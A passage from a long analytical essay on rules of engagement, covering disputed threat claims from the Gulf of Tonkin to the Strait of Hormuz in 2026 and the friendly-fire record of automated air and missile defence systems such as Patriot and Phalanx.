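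The drop to 14 deaths in 2012, the year of the new escalation-of-force procedure, is more promising. The number rose to 31 in 2013, but Afghan forces caused most of those deaths, so international forces caused at most 15 and seem to have kept their improvement. However, they were also handing over much of the work to Afghans who had not received the same training.

Earlier orders, including a 2005 set of rules on approving operations and ISAF's first tactical directive in 2007, did not stop the high-casualty incidents. Later directives coincided with a large fall in civilian deaths, but they came with better training, case review and years of pressure from senior leaders. That combination probably saved hundreds of lives, mostly by changing when commanders used air power. The evidence that it made soldiers better at recognising hostile intent is much weaker.

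### The soldiers' objection

Many soldiers thought these limits put them at greater risk in order to protect civilians. A British soldier told Gaston about a patrol in Helmand in late 2011 that came under fire from a compound. The men couldn't see who was shooting, and headquarters would not let them fire back until it had received video of the scene from a helicopter. A German soldier described watching armed Taliban fighters move into firing positions while his superiors refused permission to shoot, because the fighters were not yet an imminent danger.

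Restraint can also leave civilians unprotected. A human rights investigator who had worked in the Central African Republic said that armed gangs knew French peacekeepers could do very little under their rules. The gangs sometimes threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers to taunt them.

Other soldiers disagreed, including a British commander who said the restrictions "didn't stop people from protecting themselves". The ISAF directives explicitly preserved self-defence, so some of the refusals soldiers described probably came from national rules, or from cautious superiors who were stricter than the directives required.

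Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the effort to protect civilians did not appear to increase friendly casualties or harm the mission. This is the most direct evidence against the objection that such restraint endangers troops, but the public paper doesn't show the underlying analysis, and its publisher had helped to shape the effort. More coalition troops died in 2010 than in any other year of the war, but ISAF was also sending more troops into the most dangerous districts, so the increase doesn't prove that McChrystal's directive led to the deaths. A fair test would compare similar units in similar places under different rules, and nobody seems to have published one.

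Evidence also suggests that killing civilians endangered soldiers later. Shortland and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Condra and others, which found a "revenge effect". In an average-sized Afghan district, an ISAF incident that caused two civilian casualties led to about one more insurgent attack over the next six weeks. If that estimate is right, a patrol that holds fire may take on more risk itself but reduce the risk to later patrols, so the soldiers' complaint and the generals' policy could both be justified.

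### What happened to the lessons

By 2013 Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis (JCOA) was warning that the US military wasn't passing on what it had learned. Lessons from checkpoints in Iraq had apparently not reached Afghanistan, and lessons from air strikes in Afghanistan had not reached the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011. JCOA recommended a permanent advocate for civilian protection within the US military. Three years later the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic asked for a senior adviser at the Pentagon and permanent teams to track casualties.

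In 2022 the Defense Department adopted a plan along these lines, and it later opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study civilian harm and advise commanders. In early 2025, under Hegseth, the department moved to close the center and the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. His promise in March 2026 of "no stupid rules of engagement" did not suggest that he wanted to rebuild them.

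## Disputed claims of threat, from the Gulf of Tonkin to Hormuz in 2026

A crew misapplies the permission to defend itself when it gets the facts wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Governments and commanders can also stretch that permission by broadening the rule or exaggerating the danger to justify force that would otherwise be forbidden. Better sensors would prevent many honest mistakes, but they would do little to prevent the stretching, which happens when people write the rules, give the orders or report the evidence.

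There are four main ways to do it:

- reporting an attack that did not happen
- widening what counts as a threat
- widening who may be defended
- moving into a position where threats are certain

None of these requires a lie, and a government that does any of them may also face a real danger.

### Shooting at an empty sea

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox in international waters in the Gulf of Tonkin. Nobody seriously doubts this attack, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). Two nights later, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam's naval bases, and Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which gave him broad authority to use military force in South-East Asia.

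The second attack never took place. The most detailed evidence is in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the historian Robert Hanyok wrote for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. He found that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

The mistake began with an intercepted order telling boats to prepare for "military operations". The order named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a voyage. At 18:15 a Marine listening post in Vietnam warned that the North might be planning an operation against the destroyers. A Navy listening post in the Philippines thought the same order was about refuelling a damaged boat, but it gave its report a lower priority, and the report came out two hours after the shooting had stopped.

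Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, took the warning as fact. At 21:34 a contact appeared on the Maddox's radar, 9,800 yards away and closing at nearly 40 knots. It seemed to turn at 6,200 yards, and the combat information centre decided it had launched a torpedo, although North Vietnamese boats were supposed to launch from under 1,000 yards. Both destroyers opened fire and began to swerve. With each swerve, the rudders reflected the sound of the ships' own propellers, and the sonar picked up what sounded like more torpedoes. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

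Up to this point, the crews had misapplied the permission in good faith. The Maddox had survived a real attack two days earlier, and radar contacts on both ships seemed to confirm the warning. Herrick soon had doubts and told his superiors that the Maddox had "never positively identified a boat as such".

Officials in Washington became more confident that the attack had happened. Johnson had approved the air strikes by 14:00 local time. At 14:33 the NSA issued a translation of what looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, including the words "we had sacrificed two ships". The listening post in the Philippines had translated the phrase as "two comrades", and the NSA had merged two separate messages into one. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and the Joint Chiefs then listed five reasons for believing in the attack, two of which came from this translation.

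Two days later the NSA asked the intercept team on the Maddox for "proof" of the attack, and the team had none. The agency still reported in later summaries that the attack had happened, and it left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts. A chronology the agency finished in October used six of 59 relevant reports, and all six could suggest aggression.

Hanyok wrote that some people at the agency had wanted to support the Navy's account and had selected the evidence that fitted it. He did not allege a conspiracy, and he said that nobody had manufactured evidence. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, replied in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. He wrote that it had sent all its reports to the CIA and the military and had told them that "ships" might mean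 "comrades". The original Vietnamese text is missing, but the agency's rules allowed it to destroy such material once it had issued a final report.

Giles may be right that officials could have found the contrary evidence, but a busy official who receives a confident summary has little reason to go back through dozens of reports. The timing suggests that the mistranslation didn't cause Johnson's first decision, although it probably made the decision harder to reverse.

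### Defending someone else's troops

A government can also widen the permission to use force, even when everything it says about the enemy is true, by designating foreign forces for protection. An attack on those forces then counts as a hostile act.

American forces shot down a Syrian government jet in June 2017 and struck fighters allied with that government in February 2018. The Trump administration justified both actions as collective self-defence of the Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia that the United States supported against Islamic State. According to Just Security, the Pentagon has interpreted collective self-defence to cover "irregular partner forces or persons" as well as the armies of states.

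In Somalia, calling a strike defensive changed who had to approve it. In early 2021 the Biden administration told the military to get White House permission before attacking terrorism suspects outside conventional war zones. After a drone strike that July, the Pentagon said it had not needed permission, because commanders could already defend "designated partner forces" (Common Dreams, 2021). Colonel Klein at Kunduz had a similar incentive to declare troops in contact.

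The designation matters most when the partner is attacking. If a partner militia advances on a town, the defenders will shoot at it, and American aircraft may then bomb the defenders to protect the militia. An offensive can thus become a series of defensive strikes even if every shot is reported accurately. There is still a good case for protecting partners, who often take risks at American request and may have no air defences, but it is a case for joining their fight, which a government could make openly.

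*War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) finds that reliance on unit self-defence has grown considerably since 2001, extending from ambiguous threats in Iraq and Afghanistan to drone strikes far from any battlefield. Hathaway (2023) warns that each new American claim of self-defence gives other states an argument they can use.

### The order about harassment in 2020

The clearest examples of officials changing what counts as a threat come from the Persian Gulf. On 15 April 2020, eleven gunboats of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) repeatedly crossed the bows and sterns of six American vessels, coming within 10 yards of one. Nobody fired, but a week later President Trump wrote that he had told the Navy to "shoot down and destroy" Iranian gunboats that "harass our ships at sea". Taken literally, this would have let a captain fire on a boat even if he did not expect it to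 attack.

General John Hyten, the military's second-ranking officer, interpreted the order under the existing standard of hostile intent and hostile act. "We know how to translate that into our rules of engagement," he told reporters (Defense One's *Will the US Navy Sink Iranian Fast Boats in the Gulf?* (2020)). Trump later said that the rules did not need to change, according to Lawfare. Iran called the accusation of harassment a "fake Hollywood tale".

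The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Durward Johnson examined the order in Just Security's *Iranian Gunboat Harassment and the Rules of Engagement*. They thought the commander on 15 April had been right to hold fire because the boats, though armed, showed no sign that they were about to fire. In their view, harassment alone does not usually demonstrate hostile intent. If Trump meant that the Navy would fire with no attack under way or imminent, the threat itself broke the UN Charter.

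Craig Martin, another lawyer, agreed with that conclusion in Just Security's *On Iranian Gunboats*, but objected to using the SROE to judge what the law allows. He argued that a broad reading of the clause about threats to "preclude or impede the mission" of US forces goes beyond most understandings of self-defence.

His objection suggests that a government can broaden what counts as hostile intent by giving a ship a new mission, without changing the definition. An Iranian boat can do little to impede a patrol short of attacking, but it can impede a mission to keep a strait open by threatening to stop merchant ships.

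Iran answered the 2020 order with its own. The IRGC's commander, Hossein Salami, told his navy to target any American forces "who want to threaten" Iranian ships, according to the Crisis Group. Captains on both sides then had public orders vaguer than the usual standard. Under Schelling's model, that gives each side more reason to fear the other.

### Mines and merchant ships in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. A ceasefire began in early April, and on 13 April the US Navy started to blockade Iranian ports.

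On 23 April Trump ordered the Navy to "shoot and kill" any boat laying mines in the strait (Sutherland, *Trump Orders U.S. Navy to 'Shoot and Kill' Any Boat Laying Mines*, 2026). His order was much narrower than the one in 2020. The Sanremo handbook lists laying mines as a sign of hostile intent, and a mine in a shipping lane endangers everyone who passes. The danger was probably real, because American officials said Iran had laid more mines that week (TWZ, *Trump Puts Out Kill Order On Iran's Small Boats*, 2026).

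The order widened within a day. *Joint Force Enforces Maritime Blockade in Gulf of Oman, Globally* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that the Navy could also destroy fast boats that attempted to "disrupt passage" or were "otherwise threatening" American shipping or forces. A crew can see a boat laying mines, but "disrupt passage" might describe a boat that attacks a tanker, orders it to stop or merely gets in its way.

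The U.S. military's rules reportedly changed again in early May. Ma (2026), in *Battle for Hormuz begins as U.S. military fights off Iranian attacks*, relays an Axios report that American forces could now strike immediate threats to ships crossing the strait, such as IRGC fast boats and missile batteries. The change mainly let American forces defend more ships, much as President Reagan's had in 1988. If the rules used the word "immediate", they set a stricter standard than the SROE's definition of imminence, but the word may have been a reporter's paraphrase.

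### Three grounds for firing on a vessel

American forces fired on many vessels that year, for different legal reasons. The examples in this table show what each reason requires.

| Ground | What the crew has to establish | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent or a hostile act | The boat is attacking or about to attack | Six boats sunk on 4 May |
| Membership of an enemy force | The boat belongs to the enemy's navy | Probably the more than 60 small boats hit on 7 July |
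| Blockade enforcement | The ship is trying to run the blockade and has ignored warnings | The container ship Touska, disabled on 19 April |

The Touska threatened nobody. A destroyer's crew warned the ship for six hours, fired five warning shots, told its sailors to leave the engine room and then fired nine inert rounds into the engine. The decision to fire did not depend on hostile intent, so the case is not evidence for or against that standard.

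In an armed conflict, forces may attack enemy warships without warning because of their status alone, but a merchant vessel becomes a target only through its conduct, such as laying mines or passing on tactical intelligence (Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*). US Central Command called the July attack "offensive", according to Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran after attacks on vessels in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In September an American official said that further strikes were meant to "mow the lawn" by reducing future attacks, according to Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran tankers under new "tanker for tanker" policy* (2026). Destroying weapons that an enemy might use next month can be lawful in war, but it is not a response to an imminent attack.

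During the spring ceasefire, the United States preferred to describe its strikes as defensive. After hitting missile sites and suspected minelayers in late May, Central Command called the attacks "self-defense strikes" and said it had shown restraint (TWZ's *Another Day Of Uncertainty In The Strait* (2026)). This wording let the United States use force while maintaining that the ceasefire still held. The detailed rules of engagement are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether crews had to see a threat before firing or only had to recognise an IRGC boat.

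### The boats of 4 May

On 4 May the United States began Project Freedom, an operation to guide merchant ships through the strait. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that Iran had fired cruise missiles and drones and sent small boats against commercial ships. He said that Navy and Army helicopters had sunk six of the boats. The Aviationist's *MH-60S and AH-64 Helicopters Destroy Iranian Boats* (2026) noted that the military gave no other details of the helicopter attack. Trump put the number of boats sunk at seven, according to Newser's *US Military Says It Fought Iranian Forces in Hormuz* (2026).

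Iran's account came from a military source, who told the Tasnim news agency that American forces had destroyed two civilian cargo boats sailing from Khasab, in Oman, towards the Iranian coast, and had killed five people (Shafaq News' *US strikes on Iranian cargo boats leave five dead* (2026)). Dawn's *Iranian media says US killed 5 civilians in Hormuz Strait operation* (2026) relays the broader claim that all six boats were civilian.

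No independent finding seems to have settled the matter since. Each government had a reason to prefer its own version. If the American account was right, Iran had broken the ceasefire by sending boats to attack shipping. If the Iranian account was right, the United States had killed traders at the start of a mission that Trump had presented as humanitarian.

Cooper's account has some support. The United Arab Emirates reported Iranian missiles that day, and the British military reported two cargo vessels on fire, so the threat the helicopter crews responded to was probably not invented. Tehran neither confirmed nor denied the attacks outright, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. tries to force open the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

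The Iranian claim is also geographically plausible. Michigan Public's *The U.S. fights to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that American authorities had just advised merchant ships to use Oman's side of the strait. A cargo boat going from Khasab to Iran would probably have had to cross or skirt that route, and a helicopter crew expecting an attack could have mistaken an ordinary crossing for a hostile approach.

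Both accounts may be partly true if the crews sank some attackers and some traders. If they did hit traders, the most likely explanation is a false alarm like those at checkpoints in Iraq. The public evidence does not support calling the American claim a pretext.

### The dhow of 6 October

On 14 October Central Command announced that it had destroyed an Iranian-affiliated dhow, a traditional trading boat, eight days earlier. It said the dhow had been "conducting surveillance and targeting U.S. Navy ships". *U.S. Forces Destroy Iranian-Linked Dhow Accused of Targeting Navy Ships* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Central Command did not name the dhow, describe the surveillance or explain how it had destroyed the boat.

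The accusation fits a Reuters report, cited by Schuler, that Iran had lost much of its coastal surveillance equipment and was using unarmed spotters in small boats to find commercial ships to attack. Passing on targeting information is another of the handbook's signs of hostile intent, and in wartime it can make a merchant vessel a lawful target.

But American forces removed the crew before destroying the dhow. That left nobody aboard to report a ship's position, so an imminent threat can't explain the destruction. The law of naval warfare provides a better explanation, because it allows a navy to destroy a captured enemy merchant vessel that it can't take to port, provided the crew are safe. Whether that rule applied depends on who owned or controlled the boat, which is unclear from the description "Iranian-affiliated".

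Nobody died, so this was a far better outcome than firing on the dhow from a distance. The Americans also had time to photograph its radios and question its crew. They may have done both, but Central Command's announcement included no such evidence.

### Going where the threats are

A force can be sure of meeting a threat if it goes where someone has promised to attack it. In 1964 the American destroyer Maddox was collecting intelligence along a coast that South Vietnamese commandos were raiding under an American plan. Hanyok found that American listening posts knew the patrol was meant to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions. After a raid on 3 August, North Vietnam accused the destroyers on patrol of taking part. They had not, but the suspicion was reasonable.

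This is weaker evidence of a trap than it may seem, because different officers managed the raids and the patrols, and the Maddox's crew apparently did not know about the specific raids. Stimulating a reaction could have meant getting coastal radars to switch on. But the government told the public that its ships had been innocent passers-by, and McNamara assured the Senate that the patrols had no connection with South Vietnamese operations. Without the context of the raids, an attack on the ships looked entirely unprovoked.

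The Vincennes raised the same problem in 1988 when it chased gunboats into Iranian waters, and so did Project Freedom in the Strait of Hormuz. Navy officials had previously described the strait as a "kill box", and an Iranian general warned that any foreign military force approaching it would come under attack. Sending warships and helicopters there made a clash very likely.

The threat of attack was not enough reason for the Navy to stay away. Neutral merchant ships have a legal right to use the strait even in wartime, and if a threat were enough to make an escort improper, anyone could close a waterway by threatening to shoot. A better test is whether the force had a reason to be there that would still make sense if nobody attacked it. Guiding stranded ships to safety meets that test, unlike a patrol whose main value is the reaction it provokes. Officials should also have to weigh the predictable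 clash when they approve the mission, instead of treating it afterwards as a surprise that the other side caused.

### Making the claim checkable

Outsiders can seldom test a claim of hostile intent. The side that fired holds the radar tracks, video and radio recordings, and the target has often sunk. The surviving witnesses usually belong to the side that was fired on. If the shot prevented an attack, the attack never happened, so the wreckage can look the same whether the shot was justified or mistaken.

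Secrecy then delays correction. Hanyok's article appeared in a classified journal in 2001 and became public in 2005, 41 years after the false report. By then a researcher had requested it and The New York Times had learned that senior officials were resisting its release, according to the National Security Archive. The White House and the Pentagon have also delayed or failed to submit required reports to Congress on collective self-defence and other subjects (Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Unchecked and Uncooperative*).

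Several changes would make such claims easier to check:

- **State the ground at once.** The military should say whether it fired because of a hostile act, hostile intent, enemy status or a blockade, and describe what the target did. It would then be harder to change the justification later.
- **Keep the whole record.** This includes evidence against the threat, such as the report about refuelling in 1964, and the original text behind any translation.
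- **Give a copy to someone outside the chain of command.** An inspector general or a congressional committee can examine secret sensor data without publishing it, and a fixed release date would stop officials from delaying indefinitely.
- **Save physical evidence.** If forces have time to remove a crew, they have time to photograph the equipment.
- **Use records that neither side controls.** Ports, insurers and commercial satellite companies may know where a boat came from.

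Military officers can reasonably object that publishing sensor data would show an enemy what their radars can detect. That justifies delaying publication or blurring some details, but not withholding the time and place of a strike. The Navy has already released detailed investigations of shootdowns by the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, though only in cases where it could not claim that the aircraft was hostile.

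Much of the useful evidence about the boats of 4 May need not be secret. Iran could publish the names of the five dead and the registrations of the two boats. Oman could check whether those boats left Khasab that day, and the United States could release the helicopters' video.

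## The record of automated defensive weapons

Outsiders struggle to check a captain's claim of hostile intent partly because he made the judgement in his head. For an automated weapon, engineers and officers have to write down in advance what counts as a threat. Governments keep most of these criteria secret, but accident investigations have revealed some details.

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have been in service for decades. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun, a ship's last defence against missiles. Aegis is the combat system that the Vincennes and the Gettysburg carried, and Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence missile system. Under defined conditions, all three can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

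### How the machine decides

A radar detects an object and tracks it. A computer calculates the object's course, speed and height from its successive positions, then compares them with stored criteria. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes the usual tests, which check whether the object is moving as a threat would, whether it is inside an approved engagement zone and, on some systems, whether it gives a friendly IFF reply.

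What happens next depends on the mode the operators have chosen. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system needs an operator's authorisation to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Bode and Watts point out that the two modes can be almost the same under time pressure, because an operator with only seconds to approve a target has little more than a brief chance to veto the shot.

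Phalanx also has a manual and an automatic mode. Aegis is more adjustable, since operators can enter "doctrine" that sets how the combat system reacts automatically to particular threats. A US Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists factors for evaluating a threat: its position relative to the defended zone, its identification, and its course, speed and altitude.

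Suppose officers set a ship's system to engage anything within 20 nautical miles that is flying towards the ship below 1,000 feet, faster than 450 knots and without a friendly IFF reply. (The numbers are invented.) A sea-skimming missile would meet every condition. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down would not have met two of them, since it was above 12,000 feet and flying at about 380 knots. But a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would meet them all.

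This rule classifies anything whose speed, height and direction fall within set limits as an attacker, with no representation of its purpose. Of the signs of hostile intent in the Sanremo handbook, the rule uses only the attack profile and the distance. A crew can also ask a pilot to turn away and learn from the response, but the rule does not provide for that.

That does little harm when the object is a missile, since the attack has already begun. The danger comes from other objects that enter the same region.

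### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, describes the programmed criteria as "very broad" because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but they also cover more of the ways a friendly aircraft might fly.

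Two IFF checks could have saved the jet. The jet's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was controlling it.

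The board said the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An American investigation found that this crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

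Accounts of the time available differ widely. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds for the decision, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the jet's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The time available matters because a crew with ten seconds could do little except accept what was on the screen, while a crew with a minute could have tried to call the neighbouring battery.

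After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which carried its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

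In the third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The battery had seemed to be an enemy missile site. The battery fired no missiles, and nobody was hurt. A radar beam can itself look like hostile intent, so an automated weapon can provoke an attack on itself before it fires.

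The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An IFF fault contributed to the Gettysburg's mistake 21 years later. The board also found that Patriot, Aegis and the radar planes did not share information well, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The board recommended giving operators more control.

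### How the Army came to trust the software

Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike, and there was little at that altitude to confuse with a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

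That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army left the war confident in the system. Later tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix this, and Hawley found that operators' training did not include warnings about it either. In a 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in following other air traffic "have atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

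Hawley had warned about overreliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his explanation is more than hindsight. One of the Army's investigators told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. He also admits that specialists in his own field, whose job was to assess how well soldiers could use Patriot, failed to warn of the danger as the system became more automated. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the Patriot and Vincennes incidents both stemmed from flaws in how the military acquires systems and develops their software.

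More human control might not have prevented the two losses. The Defense Science Board's recommendation depends on operators being able to step in when the software is wrong, and Hawley doubts that they can do so reliably. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for a rare failure, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

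Hawley's answer is to develop expertise by keeping operators in the job longer, having them practise on difficult cases and letting them learn from experience when to trust the system. The Army began teaching trainees to question Patriot's classifications and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley reports that in a later test of upgraded software, crews still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. Many of them had not met their training goals beforehand, so the test is better evidence about hurried training than about whether expert operators could do the job.

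### Two Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi anti-ship missile flew towards allied warships, including the battleship USS Missouri. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The Missouri had also fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, and one went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

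The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* calls this a malfunction without explaining it. Chaff is supposed to fool radar, so the gun may have applied its criteria correctly. In either case, a friendly ship was in the line of fire. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the Missouri's own four Phalanxes were also set to engage automatically and did not fire.

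The second accident was in June 1996, when an American A-6E attack jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific. Yugiri's crew were supposed to identify the jet before firing at the target, but their Phalanx hit the jet instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. A Japanese official at first suspected a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996)). The eventual finding was human error, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

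A towed target has the same course and speed as the aircraft pulling it, and nearly the same height, so the crew could not use those measurements to tell the two apart. They had to judge for themselves which was the target and got it wrong, so requiring a person to choose the target did not help in this case.

### When there are only seconds

The Stark's crew had the opposite problem in 1987. Their Phalanx was normally in manual mode, and they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). The captain said he had only a few seconds after a lookout saw the missile. A technician was also away from his post. A gun already in automatic mode would have depended less on him, though nobody can show that it would have stopped the missile.

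On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile less than a nautical mile away (Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024)). American destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. At 300 metres a second, a plausible speed for an anti-ship cruise missile, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. Nobody could identify the missile, get permission to fire and aim a gun by hand in that time.

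The case for automation is even stronger for ballistic missile defence. Hawley says that intercepting ballistic missiles is too complicated and too quick for people to control each step. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. They were not the hardest possible test, because they were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

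Restricting these weapons also carries risks. After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively made Patriot unusable, because a ballistic missile could arrive before permission did. The restriction led to no deaths, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas. Hawley severely criticises the Army's use of automatic mode, but still wants it available for attacks by many missiles at once, which could overwhelm human operators.

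Bode and Watts argue that automation has made human control over particular shots increasingly meaningless. Their evidence includes the Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner, the downing of Flight 752, and the aircraft lost to Patriot missiles. But people chose to fire in the first two cases, and the Vincennes's computer had correctly measured the airliner's climb. These cases therefore can't show that automation makes mistaken shots more common.

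Their practical conditions for human control are more persuasive. An operator needs to understand how the system classifies targets, know what else is in the area and be able to question its classifications. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not know enough about the surrounding air traffic, and their training had discouraged questioning the system.

### Automatic fire since 2023

The fighting in the Red Sea and the Gulf has given navies far more experience of defending ships against missiles and drones, but very little of what they learned about automatic modes is public. The Gravely's interception is the clearest candidate for automatic fire. An official would not tell Military Times why the crew had used Phalanx rather than a longer-range weapon. Lendon calls the gun automated in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, but this describes the gun's capability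 rather than the mode it was in. The official US Central Command statement (CENTCOM, 2024) does not specify the weapon or the mode. Automatic mode seems likely given how little time was available, but it is unconfirmed.

The mistaken shots of this period do not provide a known case of automatic fire either. The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, and although some early reports on the F-15Es lost over Kuwait suspected a Patriot, later ones point to a Kuwaiti fighter. Ships may have used automatic modes many times without anyone reporting it, since announcements that a ship shot down a missile rarely mention whether a person or the system decided to fire.

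### What else fits the profile

The public record suggests that automated defensive weapons work best where almost nothing harmless moves like the target, and are most dangerous where friendly or civilian traffic moves like it.

| Task | What else could meet the criteria | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot against ballistic missiles, 2003 | Almost nothing real, but interference can create a false track | Eight or nine of nine missiles stopped; one friendly jet lost |
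| Patriot against anti-radiation missiles, 2003 | A jet descending to land without a working IFF | No real missile engaged; one friendly jet lost |
| Phalanx against anti-ship missiles | Chaff, or aircraft flying close to the ship | A missile stopped in 2024; a friendly ship hit in 1991 |

The first two rows cover the same system in the same war. The numbers are tiny, but the difference is what we would expect if traffic matters as much as software. The loss of the F/A-18 also shows the limit of the rule, because a distinctive target does not protect anyone when a sensor detects something that isn't there.

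Location matters for the same reason. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, critics told Time magazine that Aegis was better suited to the open ocean than to the crowded Gulf. Automatic fire would be particularly unsuitable against small boats. Phalanx can engage them, but speed and heading together can't distinguish attackers from harmless boats moving fast. A commander could reasonably leave the gun in automatic mode against sea-skimming missiles while requiring a person to decide whether to fire on any boat.

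It is much harder to say how reliable these weapons are overall. For Patriot in 2003, both the mistakes and the engagements are public, but the error rate can be calculated in two ways, with very different results. Patriot hit friendly aircraft in 18% of its engagements. The risk to a coalition aircraft was about one in 20,000 per flight, averaged over the whole campaign, including flights that never came near a battery.

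Manufacturers had built more than 850 Phalanx guns by 2017, but no navy publishes how many hours its guns spend in automatic mode or how often they engage targets. Governments could release those totals, along with the number of friendly aircraft that met the firing criteria, without revealing the criteria.

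## Writing the permission into autonomous systems

Neither Phalanx nor Patriot assesses intent, but some engineers have wanted machines to apply the rules of engagement themselves. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the best-known early design. He developed it with US Army funding and published it in a 2007 technical report and then in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009).

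### The ethical governor

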